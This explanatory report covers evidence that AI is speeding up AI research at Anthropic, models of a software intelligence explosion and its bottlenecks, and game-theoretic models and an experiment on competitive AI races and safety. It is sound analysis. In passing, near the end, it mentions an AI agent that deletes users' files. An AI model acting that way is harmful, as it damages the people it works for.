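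Surveys are easier to run than trials. In one that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant said AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of added value, perhaps because they knew about the trial. In retrospect, participants thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time of the trial, which found that AI slowed developers down.

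In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about 4 times as much, though Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

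### Are the models improving faster?

Another approach is to measure how quickly models improve and then ask how much of any acceleration comes from AI. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Over 11 weeks, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

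The result depends on how METR analyses the scores. Other reasonable choices give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4. The 1.4 figure could mean that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent progress look too fast, or that other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. The index covers well-specified tasks, so progress on the messier work that companies pay people to do may have been slower.

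Models can also start improving faster for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, long before AI wrote most of Anthropic's code. This was roughly when models that reason step by step before answering arrived. METR's comparison period begins at about the same time, so the new acceleration comes on top of the 2024 one.

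METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the new acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On the central estimate, which rises by 0.9 from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the rise. METR also found that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, so most of the gain seems to come from people working with AI.

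Doubling the pace of progress would require much more than doubling research productivity. If software accounts for half of the improvement in models, as in the earlier example, software progress has to triple to double the total. That takes nine times as much research work, because software progress grows with the square root of that work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used a similar method and estimated that researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. She raised this to about 10 because easy discoveries run out sooner when research speeds up. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

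Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that a fivefold speedup of researchers would be enough to double the pace of progress, while Anthropic had implied that it would take a speedup of about 40 times. Anthropic employees have informally reported speedups of about 12 times from the company's internal models. If that is accurate, AI could explain a doubling by Cotra's or Redwood's estimate but not by Anthropic's. Better estimates of how much researcher speedups increase overall progress would also help show whether the acceleration can reinforce itself.

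### Who benefits from high or low figures

AI companies can benefit from either a high or a low estimate of this speedup. A high estimate can impress investors, and it supports Amodei's argument that the whole industry should slow down. A low one can help a company stay below limits it has set for itself. Cotra explains that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company reaches when AI plausibly makes progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much.

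In its public risk report for August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. The public statement was therefore defensible but sounded more certain than the private one. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the twofold threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

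METR has its own interests, since evidence of rapid acceleration makes its work seem more important and it relies on AI companies for access. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

Anthropic also controlled what METR could publish. It removed most of the main evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the details could help other developers go faster. The removed material included METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the acceleration. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

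Earlier in 2026, METR examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report on catastrophic risks (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). Anthropic now plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making such reporting compulsory. Without such access, outsiders can test only the models that companies release. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that those models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos Preview and no lasting acceleration. Including the unreleased models makes the case for a lasting acceleration much stronger.

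## Could AI research keep accelerating on its own?

The recent rise in the pace of improvement in Anthropic's models could be a one-time increase, or the start of a process in which each improvement brings the next one sooner. Anthropic writes that AI able to design its own successor is "not inevitable" but could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

Better AI would do more of the research, and do it faster, which would have much the same effect as hiring researchers. This larger effective workforce would then produce better AI, which would enlarge the workforce again.

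Chan and colleagues estimate how large this workforce could be. OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that counts as a researcher's working day, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier developers now employ. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

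Better software could enlarge this workforce without new chips. If a new version needs half the computing power to do the same work, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Companies can also deploy better software almost at once, whereas chip factories and data centres take years to build. A *software-driven intelligence explosion* is AI progress that keeps accelerating through better software alone.

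### When the pace rises and when it falls

Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Whether a growing workforce can keep ahead of this depends on the *returns to research effort*, or r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. The research group Forethought argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate.

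Call software efficiency A and the total research done so far R. Then:

A = R^r

If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, the amount it does each month rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of R is that month's research divided by the total so far, and the growth rate of A is r times as high. Since R = A^(1/r), the growth rate of A is proportional to:

A ÷ A^(1/r) = A^(1 − 1/r)

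Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/r).

Suppose r is 1.5. When software efficiency doubles, the AI workforce doubles too, but the total research behind it has grown only by a factor of 1.59. Efficiency therefore grows 2 ÷ 1.59 = 1.26 times as fast. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next three would take about 9.5, 7.6 and 6 months.

If r is 0.7, doubling efficiency takes 2.69 times as much research in total, but the workforce only doubles. The growth rate therefore falls by 26 percent each time, so successive doublings take 12, 16 and 22 months. Software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays the same.

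With an r of 1.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than five years. This can't happen in practice, because physical limits on software must eventually push r below 1. The formula also assumes that AI does all of the research, that it always has enough chips for experiments and data for training, and that each improvement is put to use instantly.

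### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They compared growth in the number of published papers, a stand-in for research effort, with how quickly software became more efficient. Their central estimates range from about 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models.

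Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times as fast as it does today within about a year and a half of full automation. They start from an estimate that better software doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. The table applies the simple formula above to the same starting point.

| r | Change in growth rate per doubling | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
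|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −26% | Never |
| 1.0 | None | Never |
| 1.2 | +12% | 37 months |
| 1.5 | +26% | 20 months |
| 1.9 | +39% | 14 months |

*With a first doubling of 4.5 months and no other bottlenecks*

Chan and colleagues average the estimates for the three fields, which gives an r of about 1.4 and a time of 17 months. The simple formula would give 23 months. The two results differ because the averaged estimates imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill describe figures of this kind as unrealistic. They also use a slower starting rate of software progress for language models, a doubling about every 7.6 months, which would lengthen the 17 months to about 29.

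A larger uncertainty is whether r is above 1. The 90 percent interval runs from 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and from 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning. Only the interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1.

Papers are also a poor measure of research effort. Language models borrow ideas from other fields, such as computer vision, so counting only papers on language leaves out some of the research that improved them. Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. They got about 0.96, but this method leaves out the academic research that OpenAI draws on.

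These estimates all come from years when computing power was growing very fast. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the progress attributed to software may have needed bigger training runs, in which case r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But r could also be higher than estimated, because most of the estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training run.

### Chips for experiments

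A training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers have to test their ideas on large models, which takes many chips. Millions of AI systems doing research would not help much if they were all waiting for the same chips. How much this would slow progress depends on whether careful thinking can replace experiments.

If researchers can easily substitute for chips, the estimates of r stand. Ho and Whitfill also consider a middle case, using a standard economic model and their estimate that about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending goes on computing power. In that model, doubling the researchers without adding chips produces only about 26 percent more useful research. That cuts r to a third, so a range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6, and progress slows down.

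In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used spending data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the *elasticity of substitution* between chips and researchers, which measures how readily a company replaces one with the other when their relative prices change. If the elasticity is above 1, chips and researchers can replace each other well enough for an intelligence explosion to be possible, but if it is below 1, a shortage of chips eventually stops the acceleration.

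Their first estimate of the elasticity was 2.58, well above 1. Chips had become much cheaper relative to salaries, and companies had responded by buying far more computing power per employee. But the most advanced models had also grown enormously, so experiments close to their size had become more expensive relative to salaries, yet companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw computing power, they got an elasticity of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

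An intelligence explosion would fail if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. More efficient software would not solve this by itself, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion.

The data are too weak to decide between the two results. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is worst for the second estimate, which depends on the number of large experiments, because it keeps that number almost constant. Researchers can already use small experiments to predict some results at larger scale, and AI might get better at making such predictions.

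*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and run experiments, found that Claude Opus 5.0 got better results when it did more thinking. In a version that made it keep thinking while experiments ran, it often predicted the results and set rules for abandoning experiments. But thinking also uses chips, and this version cost 42 percent more in total than the newer Opus 5.5.

Sceptics such as Erdil and Barnett, cited in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), argue that automating AI research alone is unlikely to accelerate progress. But a shortage of chips could prevent endless acceleration and still allow a very large one. The blog post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a case where the elasticity is a little below 1. An unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would then make software progress at most about 30 times as fast,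 which is three times the speedup in Chan and colleagues' calculation.

### Data

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In coding and mathematics, developers already get around this limit by having a model attempt problems and learn from the attempts a computer marks as correct. The same method should work fairly well for AI research, because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether it got faster. It would work less well in biology, where tests are slow and expensive.

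Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) identifies two further problems. Developers now pay experts to demonstrate difficult work, but these demonstrations will be of little use once AI is better than the experts. AI has also learned today's research methods from millions of articles and programs that people wrote, and there will be no such collection of examples for a method that AI has just invented.

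Forethought argues that these problems would slow every step by about the same proportion, so the steps would still get shorter. Steps of 12, 9 and 7 months might become 18, 13.5 and 10.5 months. This is correct if the slowdown stays constant, because it then lowers the speed without changing r. But the argument works only if r is above 1 to begin with, and the steps could get longer if each generation needed more new data than the last.

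Forethought concedes that a lack of growth in training runs could prevent an explosion, because some software improvements work better in larger runs. If progress would be half as fast without that growth, r would be half as high, and the range of 1.2 to 1.9 would become 0.6 to 0.95. Forethought counts this as a shortage of computing power, but an r below 1 would stop the acceleration however the problem is classified.

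Spending more money may help AI companies get the data they need. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, some people guess that about 20 percent of AI companies' computing power already goes into producing data. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, told Transformer that the need for data would definitely slow an intelligence explosion, because AI first needs data to learn how to research new models.

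### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Amdahl's law implies that any research people still have to do limits how much AI can speed up the whole process. Chan and colleagues cite an economic model in which an explosion in AI progress can still happen, provided AI takes over both software and hardware research quickly enough. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

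*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of improvement in AI. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much it gets done per chip on those tasks. Most earlier models combine the two, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace one outstanding researcher.

Suppose AI research consists of ten equally important tasks and AI can do seven. If AI only becomes more efficient, it finishes those seven sooner, but the research is still held up until people finish the other three. If it only becomes more capable, it can do all ten, but the same chips have to be split among more tasks. In Tadepalli's model, progress keeps accelerating only if both efficiency and capability improve fast enough.

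Tadepalli estimated how much research effort improves AI efficiency by comparing two growth rates. The amount of work AI can do with the same computing power has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. Each doubling of research effort has therefore brought slightly more than one doubling of efficiency.

He measured AI capability by METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that AI has a 50 percent chance of completing. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes a little under half of its growth to better software. From the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test, he estimated that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that previously only people could do. But METR assembled those tasks to test AI models, so they may not resemble researchers' usual work.

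| | Central estimate | 95% range | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both together | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

*Returns to research effort in Tadepalli's model*

An explosion occurs in 49 percent of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns against treating this as a probability, because he chose the inputs to cover the range of published evidence. The model also leaves out chips for experiments and assumes people always do some of the tasks, so it cannot describe full automation.

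Tadepalli's firmer result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because it has the lower returns in 80 percent of the simulations. Figures on how much research AI does, such as Anthropic's 26 percent, mostly concern capability. Companies would reveal more about the chance of an explosion by publishing how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed task is falling. Knowing that rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty in his model, more than all of its other inputs combined.

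### Training time

A large training run can take three months or more, however clever the researchers are. Developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by making training more efficient, but nobody knows the limits of either approach.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that the formula for r treats progress as continuous, whereas AI has to finish one improvement before it can use it to make the next. He calls the time this takes the *generation time*, and proves that progress can become infinite within a limited period only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Bigger improvements in each generation cannot make up for a minimum generation time.

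If each generation took at least a month, there could be no more than 12 in a year. But if each were twice as good as the one before, the twelfth would still be 4,096 times as good as the starting model. Ord's proof rules out infinite progress but not an explosion in the ordinary sense. He thinks progress could accelerate while generation times fall, then continue at a fast but steady rate of growth, and level off as software approaches some limit.

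Ord also shows that short-term measurements cannot establish whether an explosion is under way, because the returns may change later. Small errors matter a great deal near the threshold, where several of the estimates of r lie. Even the choice of scale can change the answer. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen at a roughly steady rate, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

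He adds that AI progress could become dangerously fast without accelerating further. A constant tenfold speedup would fit a decade of human-paced progress into each year.

### How strong the loop is now

AI progress could sustain its own acceleration before AI does all of the research. According to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They estimate that each point has added about 9 percent since coding agents came out.

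A gain of 9 percent per point makes research 2.4 times as productive over ten points, compared with about four times at the required rate. At 9 percent, the recent acceleration at Anthropic would still depend on growing numbers of chips and staff. However, the 9 percent figure is rough and relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and the effect seems to be increasing. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors reviewed the possible bottlenecks and did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

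### Less time for workers and governments to adjust

If AI progress became ten times as fast, a bookkeeper who took a two-year nursing course would finish it after the equivalent of 20 years of progress at today's pace. A government that needed three years to pass a law and open retraining centres would open them after the equivalent of 30 years. Workers might train for an occupation that AI could not do when they enrolled but could do by the time they qualified.

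Faster progress in AI models does not speed up their adoption by the same amount. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes the two and suggests that better models will remove fewer barriers to adoption than people often assume. In Levy Yeyati's economic model, workers suffer more when firms adopt AI quickly. If AI models improved ten times as fast but firms reorganised at the old speed, workers might avoid much of that extra harm.

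Physical work would probably change later than office work, because a software explosion would not by itself produce robots or the factories that make them. Chan and colleagues note that even superhuman AI would have to wait for scientific experiments, supplies of specialised materials and regulators.

A company may take months to connect its first AI system to its records and fit it into its procedures, but it can switch to a better model in an afternoon. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe may therefore give workers less time to adjust in firms that have already reorganised around AI.

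AI might also get much better at research without getting much better at other jobs, which Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration in "narrow" capabilities. Forethought expects a temporary gap of this kind, because it thinks AI would use its research skill to invent a way of learning from as few examples as a person needs. Developers could then gather enough data on most occupations within months. If that is right, many kinds of office work could become automatable at nearly the same time, as Amodei fears.

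An explosion could also bring large benefits. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that widespread use of the resulting AI could greatly increase production and the pace of invention outside AI. Governments would then have more income to share, but would still need time to set up a way to share it.

Employment figures might give little warning that AI research was accelerating on its own. Ho and Whitfill point out that companies could concentrate on automating their own research instead of selling AI to the rest of the economy. Chips used for automated research cannot serve customers at the same time, so this acceleration could even slow job losses at first. Unemployment might still be low when the companies began to sell the resulting AI.

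## Does competition reduce safety in models and experiments?

A company whose AI research was accelerating could slow down to check its systems, but a rival might then overtake it. Economists and other researchers have modeled this choice, and an experiment has tested how people make a simplified version of it. In most of the models, competition makes developers less careful when safety work slows them down. The models differ on whether rivals can hold back without a rule that binds them all.

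### Racing to the precipice

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works. At a level of 0.6, there is a 40 percent chance of a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

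A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team is equally happy for a rival to succeed, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and both know that one leads by 0.3 in skill. If the leader chose full safety, the follower could win by setting its own safety just below 0.7. The leader therefore has to cut its safety too, and the follower responds with another cut. They stop when the leader's safety reaches 0.3, because the follower could then win only by cutting its safety to zero, which would guarantee a disaster. The risk of disaster is then 70 percent, even though a disaster would ruin both teams.

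With two teams that know each other's skill, the general result is:

leader's safety = lead ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

If enmity were 0.5, the follower would gain something from the leader's success, and the leader could afford a safety level of 0.6.

When teams know nobody's skill, including their own, and skill ranges from 0 to 1, each chooses a safety level of:

1 ÷ (number of teams × e), again up to 1

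A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But a team with many rivals will probably lose anyway, so it risks less by making its own AI more dangerous.

| Teams | e = 0.5, skills unknown | e = 0.5, skills known | e = 1, skills unknown | e = 1, skills known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 42% | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 33% | 53% | 67% | 75% |
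| 5 | 60% | 67% | 80% | 83% |

*Average chance of disaster, calculated from the model with skill ranging from 0 to 1*

The risk rises with more teams, more enmity between them, and knowledge of one another's skill. Armstrong and colleagues found the effect of knowledge surprising. A team that knows it is far ahead can be more careful, but teams that know they are close keep cutting safety to get ahead of each other, and on average this adds more risk than the leaders' caution removes. A wider range of skill among teams lowers the risk. If skill ranged from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the risk would fall by as much as if enmity had halved.

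*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on this model to study a promise by AI companies to share extreme profits. Such a promise could lower enmity, because the losers would also gain from the winner's success.

### More companies, or richer ones

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

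When enough companies are competing, they race to build AGI even though each would prefer that nobody built it. Suppose success is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe costs every company 400, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent. Winning is worth an average of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −50. But a company that drops out while its rivals continue faces an average loss of 120. If it stays in as one of five equal competitors, its one-in-five chance of the prize reduces that loss to 106.

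This could explain why some company leaders warn about AI, ask for regulation and keep building it. According to UChicago Harris (2026), Bueno de Mesquita said that firms may support common rules because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. However, a company that wanted rules to keep out new competitors would behave in much the same way, so the model cannot distinguish between the two motives.

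In the model, the case for restricting chips also depends on the number of companies. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few companies, it also makes AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. Restricting chips would then delay AGI but make it more dangerous. When there are many companies, more resources make AGI less safe, so restricting chips would both delay it and make it safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers or a cautious public AI project can sometimes help.

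### When rivals can respond to each other

AI companies can watch and react to each other for years, which Armstrong's model leaves out because its teams choose only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time, while safety research advances steadily. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, the firms risk a disaster that would permanently end both their profits.

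Suppose a year of development at full speed raises a firm's own profit by about 20 percent and lowers its rival's by about 10 percent, while safety research moves at half that speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by about 10 percent a year, compared with 5 percent if they keep pace with safety research. Both firms therefore gain more by racing if the yearly risk of disaster is below 5 percent.

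A leader has more to lose by slowing down if its rival never does. Slowing to the pace of safety research reduces the leader's annual growth by 10 points and avoids the danger only until the rival catches up.

| Yearly risk once AI outruns safety research | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing |
| 5 to 10% | Racing, or keeping pace with safety research |
| Above 10% | Keeping pace with safety research |

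*Invented figures, with a risk that does not grow as AI gets further ahead*

Between 5 and 10 percent, each firm does best by copying the other. Both would rather keep pace with safety research, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced too. The blog post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also rejects that common comparison.

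Expectations therefore matter, possibly for countries as well as firms. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence and that the US should avoid provoking it.

Faster safety research also helps. If it ran at 80 percent of full speed, the two thresholds would fall to 2 and 4 percent, because keeping pace would mean giving up less growth.

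The risk can be high even below the thresholds at which firms slow down. In the original example, both firms would still race at a risk of 4 percent a year, which adds up to about one in three over a decade, because they count only their own lost profits. Firms that also cared about everyone else's losses would slow down at a lower risk.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. Companies often use a model internally before releasing it, so a firm could speed up without its rival noticing. If the rival took a year to notice, the firm would gain a lead worth half a year of full-speed work. If the risk were 5.5 percent a year and firms discounted future profits by 15 percent a year, they could hold development to the pace of safety research only if the delay in noticing were shorter than about a year. At a risk of 7 percent, they could do so even with a delay of nearly five years. Fudenberg and Koh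 suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay.

Information about rivals therefore improves safety in Fudenberg and Koh's model but reduces it in Armstrong's. Armstrong's teams learn who is ahead before making a one-time choice, which tempts close rivals to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that learns its rival has slowed down can reward it by slowing down too.

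Transparency can still backfire when firms distrust each other. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if all his competitors paused too. Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop only once and suspect that their rival may never stop. If trust is low, they race until disaster. If trust is moderate, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster. In that case, detecting a rival's stop somewhat faster can make an early stop less likely, because each firm prefers to wait until it sees the other stop.

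### What the prize adds to the speed

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three companies, using illustrative numbers. The race covers a "takeoff", from AI that automates the engineering of AI to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. Faster research improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

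Gan calculates how much a one-month delay must reduce risk before a company will accept the delay. He measures risk as *cumulative hazard*, the sum of the danger in each month. Under a rule shared by all companies, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough to justify the delay. A company racing its competitors requires 8.3 points, or 33 times as much.

Of the 8.3 points, 0.25 again compensates for waiting. Another 0.5 comes from the hazard externality, because each of the three companies bears only a third of the danger it adds. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

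| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing, without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

*Gan's main scenario, with three companies*

These figures illustrate how the model works. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. He also assumed that racing companies would spend half of their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of competition in the model to produce that result. The model therefore cannot be used to predict how fast companies will race or how likely a catastrophe is.

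The share of the extra risk due to the contest also depends on these inputs. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, but removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39 percent, because each force strengthens the other. The average of the two is 65 percent, but it would be 44 percent if racing carried a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent.

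The 69-month figure calls for particular caution. With only 0.06 percent of their computing power going to capability research, companies have almost stopped it. They still complete the takeoff because, in the model, their computing power doubles every six months, a nearly 3,000-fold increase over the period. Companies that had almost stopped improving their products might struggle to pay for that growth. If the common rule could delay the end of the takeoff by no more than a year, the lowest risk it could achieve would be 47 percent.

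One company's restraint reduces risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three companies cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, the others cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful because, in their model, a company that credibly commits to caution makes its rivals slow down. In Gan's model, small acts of restraint can even make rivals speed up if the prize is small compared with what every surviving company keeps.

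The White House accord of September 2026 calls for safety audits but does not limit speed. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, but it could still reduce the risk if the audits led companies to do more safety research. If they all raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of their computing power, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent, even though they would also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent. A common rule with the same level of safety research would reduce the risk to 4 percent.

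### An experiment with 338 people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simulated AI race. They recruited 471 people online and kept 338 in the main analysis. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant's company.

In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned a few pence in each round.

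| Your choice | Opponent chooses Safe | Opponent chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

*Your points per round*

Only players who won or tied the race risked losing all their earnings from it, and only if they had chosen Unsafe. The risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for those who always chose Unsafe, and half that for those who chose it half the time.

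The rules strongly reward a small lead. In a nine-round race in the 90 percent group, each player earns £1.18 if both always choose Safe. A player who chooses Unsafe just once against an opponent who always chooses Safe wins outright and earns £1.99 on average, after allowing for the risk. But if both always choose Unsafe, they average only 14p.

Participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent of the time in the 60 and 90 percent groups. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the results supported neither prediction.

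The other findings come from looking for patterns in the data afterwards. The clearest is that participants copied their opponents. The odds of an Unsafe choice were more than twice as high when the opponent had just made one. Participants who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead.

The evidence for an effect of falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. In the most detailed analyses, a lead made people more careful only after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, and this effect was statistically significant in only one of two versions. In a simpler analysis, people who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers overall, which is unsurprising because choosing Unsafe moved them faster.

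The result may not carry over to companies. The participants risked only a couple of pounds of their own earnings and nobody else's. An AI company also puts other people in danger, so it may have less reason to be careful than the participants did. On the other hand, the game had no customers, regulators or colleagues who might object. The experiment is some evidence that people match a rival's risk-taking, but it is little guide to how strong the effect would be among company leaders.

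*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) ran the same game with leading language models, which adopted more extreme strategies than people did. The models would therefore be a poor substitute for human players in further experiments.

### When competition does not reduce safety

Competition reduces safety in Armstrong's model because every precaution slows a team down. If customers paid more for safer AI, the extra revenue would offset part of the slowdown from some precautions. If precautions slowed teams half as much, the leader in the example with an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3 could maintain a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.3. If they didn't slow teams at all, competition would give teams no reason to cut safety. It seems realistic that customers would pay to avoid faults they notice, such as an agent that deletes files, but less realistic that they would pay to avoid a rare catastrophe none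 of them has experienced.

A wide lead also lets a company be careful. In Armstrong's model, the leader can choose full safety if its lead is at least as large as e. But companies overtake each other so often that a lead this large may not last. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even a leader keeps racing if AI is already too far ahead of safety research, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth and staying exposed to disaster for too long.

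Liability could remove the hazard externality by making each company pay for all the danger it creates. In Gan's main scenario, this would cut the risk from 75 to 33 percent even if the contest continued. Tan reaches a similar conclusion in *The Suicide Region*, where the modeled race between the US and China stops only if those who race bear the losses from ruin themselves. But ordinary liability can't make a company pay more than its assets.

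Gan's most surprising result is that companies in the model slow to the pace of the common rule if they all immediately publish their discoveries about making AI more capable. No company can then get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each discovery also makes every company's AI more dangerous, so its discoverer bears the full increase in risk.

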